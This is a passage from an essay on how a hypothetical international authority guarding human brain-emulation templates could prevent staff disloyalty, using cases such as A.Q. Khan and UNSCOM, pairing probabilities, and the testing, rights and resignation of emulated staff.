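Hammarskjöld answered in his lecture that officials may have sympathies, as judges do, but must not let them influence their work. In July 1961 he also rejected a Soviet demand to divide all Secretariat posts equally among the three groups, as the NZ Press Association's *Plans For Changed U.N. Administration* reported. Soviet delegates made similar demands in other negotiations, including the nuclear test ban talks, according to Time's *The Three Horses*. After Hammarskjöld died that September, the Soviets dropped the three-person plan but wanted his successor to consult three assistants on every issue. U Thant of Burma, who had attacked the three-person plan as a way to weaken the UN, succeeded him.

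Khrushchev's own government had provided much of the evidence for his point about neutrality. But his remedy would have given each group a veto over everyday management. Such a veto makes more sense for rare and dangerous acts. An emulation authority could have a single director and still require employees from three rival groups to be present whenever anyone unlocked a template.

### How Khan got the centrifuge designs

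Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, obtained some of the world's most sensitive technology from Urenco, apparently without being sent by any government. Urenco enriches uranium in centrifuges. Germany, the Netherlands and Britain set it up by treaty and are jointly responsible for protecting its technology (Hibbs and Rengifo 2013).

From 1972 to 1975 Khan worked for FDO, one of Urenco's Dutch contractors. *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, describes several mistakes. Because of a misunderstanding, Khan received secret documents that his clearance did not cover. He spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge, and his employer let him take documents home, where his wife helped to translate them. A joint commission of the three countries was supposed to approve any employee from a fourth country, but a security officer failed to tell it about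 Khan. FDO removed him from the centrifuge work in 1975. He then returned to Pakistan and kept asking Urenco's staff and contractors for information.

The file contains no sign that Khan arrived intending to steal anything. He may have changed his mind after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. According to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, an official Dutch inquiry could not prove that he had deliberately taken secrets, but considered it plausible that Pakistan had obtained them through him. In 2004 he confessed to selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran.

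Even a perfect background check in 1972 might have found nothing, so an emulation authority would have to repeat its checks, especially after a war or crisis in an employee's country. Its computers could also keep each file locked until several members had approved the reader, so that the safeguard did not depend on one officer remembering to ask. Since Pakistan was not a party to Urenco's treaty, the authority would also have to watch for recruitment by non-members.

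### Inspectors on loan

The Arms Control Association noted that UNSCOM, the UN commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s, relied on experts whom governments lent and paid. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* recounts press reports from January 1999 that the United States had used the inspections to learn about Saddam Hussein's security services, and that the information had helped it choose targets for air strikes. The US government confirmed that, at UNSCOM's request, it had installed equipment to intercept Iraqi radio messages. American officials reportedly gave UNSCOM's chairman and his American deputy the intercepts that concerned weapons and kept the rest. CBS News reported that a White House spokesman denied that the government had used any intelligence gathered for UNSCOM to undermine the regime.

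In March the Washington Post described a separate operation. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, American technicians hid antennas in the equipment that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office, and used them to listen to the Iraqi army. UNSCOM's leaders denied knowing about it. Iraq had already stopped the inspections in 1998, but the reports gave it a good excuse not to let UNSCOM back in.

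A UN panel recommended using UN employees wherever possible instead of borrowed experts. In *UN Resolution 1284*, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC, and made its inspectors international civil servants under Article 100. This was a sensible reform, but it would not have stopped the antenna operation, which depended on equipment a government had supplied. If members of an emulation authority contributed microscopes and computers, as ITER's members contribute parts, the authority would have to take some of that equipment apart to look for hidden transmitters. If it sent inspectors to look for secret brain laboratories, members would also want to know who had paid and equipped the inspectors.

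### Five kinds of pressure

A safeguard that works against one kind of pressure may be useless against another.

| Pressure | Example | Main safeguard | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | An employee decides that the home country needs the technology | Vetting, repeated every few years | People change their minds between checks |
| Career | A government controls the employee's next job | Long contracts and an independent pension | Scientists may not want to leave research for so long |
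| Money | A foreign agent pays off an employee's debts | Financial checks | Agents can pay relatives instead |
| Threats to family | Police question an employee's parents | Protected residence abroad for close relatives | Some relatives will stay at home |
| Legal duty | China's 2017 intelligence law obliges citizens to assist intelligence work | Legal immunity, and residence abroad after the job ends | The law still applies to anyone who goes home |

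Mixed-nationality pairs would help against all five. Nobody could access an unlocked template without a colleague from another country present. The colleague would need to know only that nobody should be copying the file, not why someone might steal it.

Long contracts would work better if employees could not go straight from the authority to a government job. Suppose 50 of the 500 staff leave each year, and the authority pays each of them $150,000 a year to stay out of government work for five years. It would be paying 250 people at any time, for a total of $37.5 million a year. That is less than a third of the $134 million assumed earlier for running one emulation.

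Only a state can grant residence, so this safeguard could make staff depend on the host government instead of their own. In 1985 the United States forbade UN employees in New York who came from six countries, including the Soviet Union, to travel more than 25 miles from UN headquarters. The rule affected about 500 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Ordering Drastic Cuts in Soviet U.N. Staff*. An employee who had broken with Moscow would have been under the same suspicion as one who worked for the KGB. Several member states of an emulation authority should therefore offer residence, so that no single government could withdraw it.

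### How many of 500 staff would be disloyal?

If each of the 500 employees independently has a 0.5% chance of secretly serving a government, the chance that all 500 are loyal is 0.995 to the 500th power, or about 8%. The chance that at least one is disloyal is therefore about 92%, and the average number of disloyal employees is 2.5.

Vetting alone would not solve this. To cut the chance of having at least one disloyal employee from 92% to 10%, the authority would have to reduce each person's chance of disloyalty to about one in 4,700. Suppose its test catches 80% of disloyal employees and wrongly accuses 5% of loyal ones. On average it would catch two disloyal employees and accuse 25 loyal ones, and there would still be a 39% chance that it had missed at least one disloyal employee. If the authority dismissed everyone who failed, it would also lose those 25 loyal employees, who would be very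 hard to replace.

Limiting access is more effective. If only 21 people could work with unlocked templates, the chance that at least one of them was disloyal would be 10%, without any improvement in vetting. Requiring people to work in pairs is better still. The chance that both members of a random pair are disloyal is one in 40,000, and among 250 pairs the chance of at least one such pair is 0.6%. Even then, the two might be working for different governments and not know that they could cooperate.

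But the calculation assumes that employees decide independently, and Soviet staff did not. If one member state supplied a quarter of the staff and could command them all, random pairing would produce about 16 pairs in which both people took its orders. Requiring partners to have different nationalities would eliminate these pairs, unless the state had also recruited foreigners or had an ally that gave its own citizens the same orders.

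### When the staff are copies

Once the authority had human templates, it could employ emulations instead of having to find hundreds of trustworthy people. If 500 copies of one person all share that person's loyalties, as Shulman expects, there is only a 0.5% chance that any are disloyal, but in that case all 500 would be. Pairing two of the copies would add no check, because if one is disloyal the other is too.

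The table compares four ways to fill 500 posts in which everyone works in pairs. In the last two rows, partners are always copies of different people.

| Staff | Chance that any are disloyal | Likely number, if any are | Chance that both partners in some pair are disloyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 different people | 92% | About 3 | 0.6% |
| 500 copies of one person | 0.5% | 500 | 0.5% |
| 250 copies each of two people | 1% | 250 | 0.0025% |
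| 50 copies each of ten people, paired in every combination | 5% | 50 | 0.1% |

Copies of two people would be the safest choice by this measure, but if one of the two proved disloyal, the authority would lose half its staff in a day. Copying ten people would make it less vulnerable, and they could come from ten countries, which members would find easier to accept. The joint inspection teams that Shulman proposes would be mixed in the same way, and each member would have an independent way to raise the alarm. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams together, which would preserve the mix of nationalities.

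Shulman's staged situations, together with direct observation of the software, might reveal disloyalty better than vetting people does. If a staged situation exposes a disloyal emulation 30% of the time, ten independent tests would miss only 2.8% of disloyal emulations, cutting the 0.5% risk to 0.014%. Each test could use a fresh copy with no memory of the others, whereas a person would begin to recognise them. The tests would probably not be independent, though, because an emulation that hid its loyalties well in one situation might do so in all ten. It might also remember from before the scan that such tests were likely. Observing the software would help only if researchers knew what disloyalty looks like in a brain, and they could build an emulation without knowing that.

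A hostile government that stole a copy of an emulated staff member could try thousands of bribes, threats and arguments on fresh copies until one worked, then use it on every copy at the authority. Resetting the authority's copies to their saved state would make this easier, because they would stay identical to the stolen one. Letting them change with experience would make them less predictable to both the hostile government and the authority.

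Testing could also be cruel. To learn whether an emulation would betray the authority to save its children, testers would have to make it believe its children were in danger, perhaps hundreds of times. If the authority gave an emulation's interests the weight Bradley and Saad ask for, it would have to give up some of the tests that Shulman's confidence depends on.

### Nationality, family and the right to resign

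Scanning destroys the donor's brain, and death normally ends a person's legal status, so an emulation might have no nationality unless a state granted it one. If copies took the donor's nationality, an authority that ran 500 copies of a Canadian engineer would have an entirely Canadian staff, even if its charter required geographical balance. If they had no nationality, no home government could claim their obedience, but they would also have no government to protect them from their employer. Each emulation could instead choose the citizenship of a member state other than the donor's home state or the host state.

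An emulation whose citizenship was changed would still love the donor's family, because it would remember the donor's husband, wife or children as its own, whether or not they accepted it. A government that arrested the donor's daughter would put pressure on all 500 copies at once. But the authority would have one family to protect instead of 500, so it could afford to offer residence abroad to cousins as well as children.

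Employment law would need larger changes. The eleven Americans whom Lie dismissed received an average of about $16,000, enough to run an emulation for roughly an hour at the prices assumed earlier. Dismissing an emulation must therefore never mean shutting it down, and a separate fund must cover its running costs. A copy that existed only for an afternoon's work could not wait months for a tribunal, so someone independent would have to approve its terms before the authority started it and be able to stop the work if the copy objected.

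The right to resign is harder to provide. A scientist who leaves takes home only what one person can remember, but an emulation that moved to computers in its home country would give that country a complete human template. If the authority forbade such moves, the emulation could never fully leave. It might be able to retire to one of the authority's sites in another country, with company, an income and no duties, while its file stayed under the members' joint control. Many people would consider that comfortable detention. An authority that could offer nothing better should tell donors so before the scan, and should probably employ human staff wherever it can.
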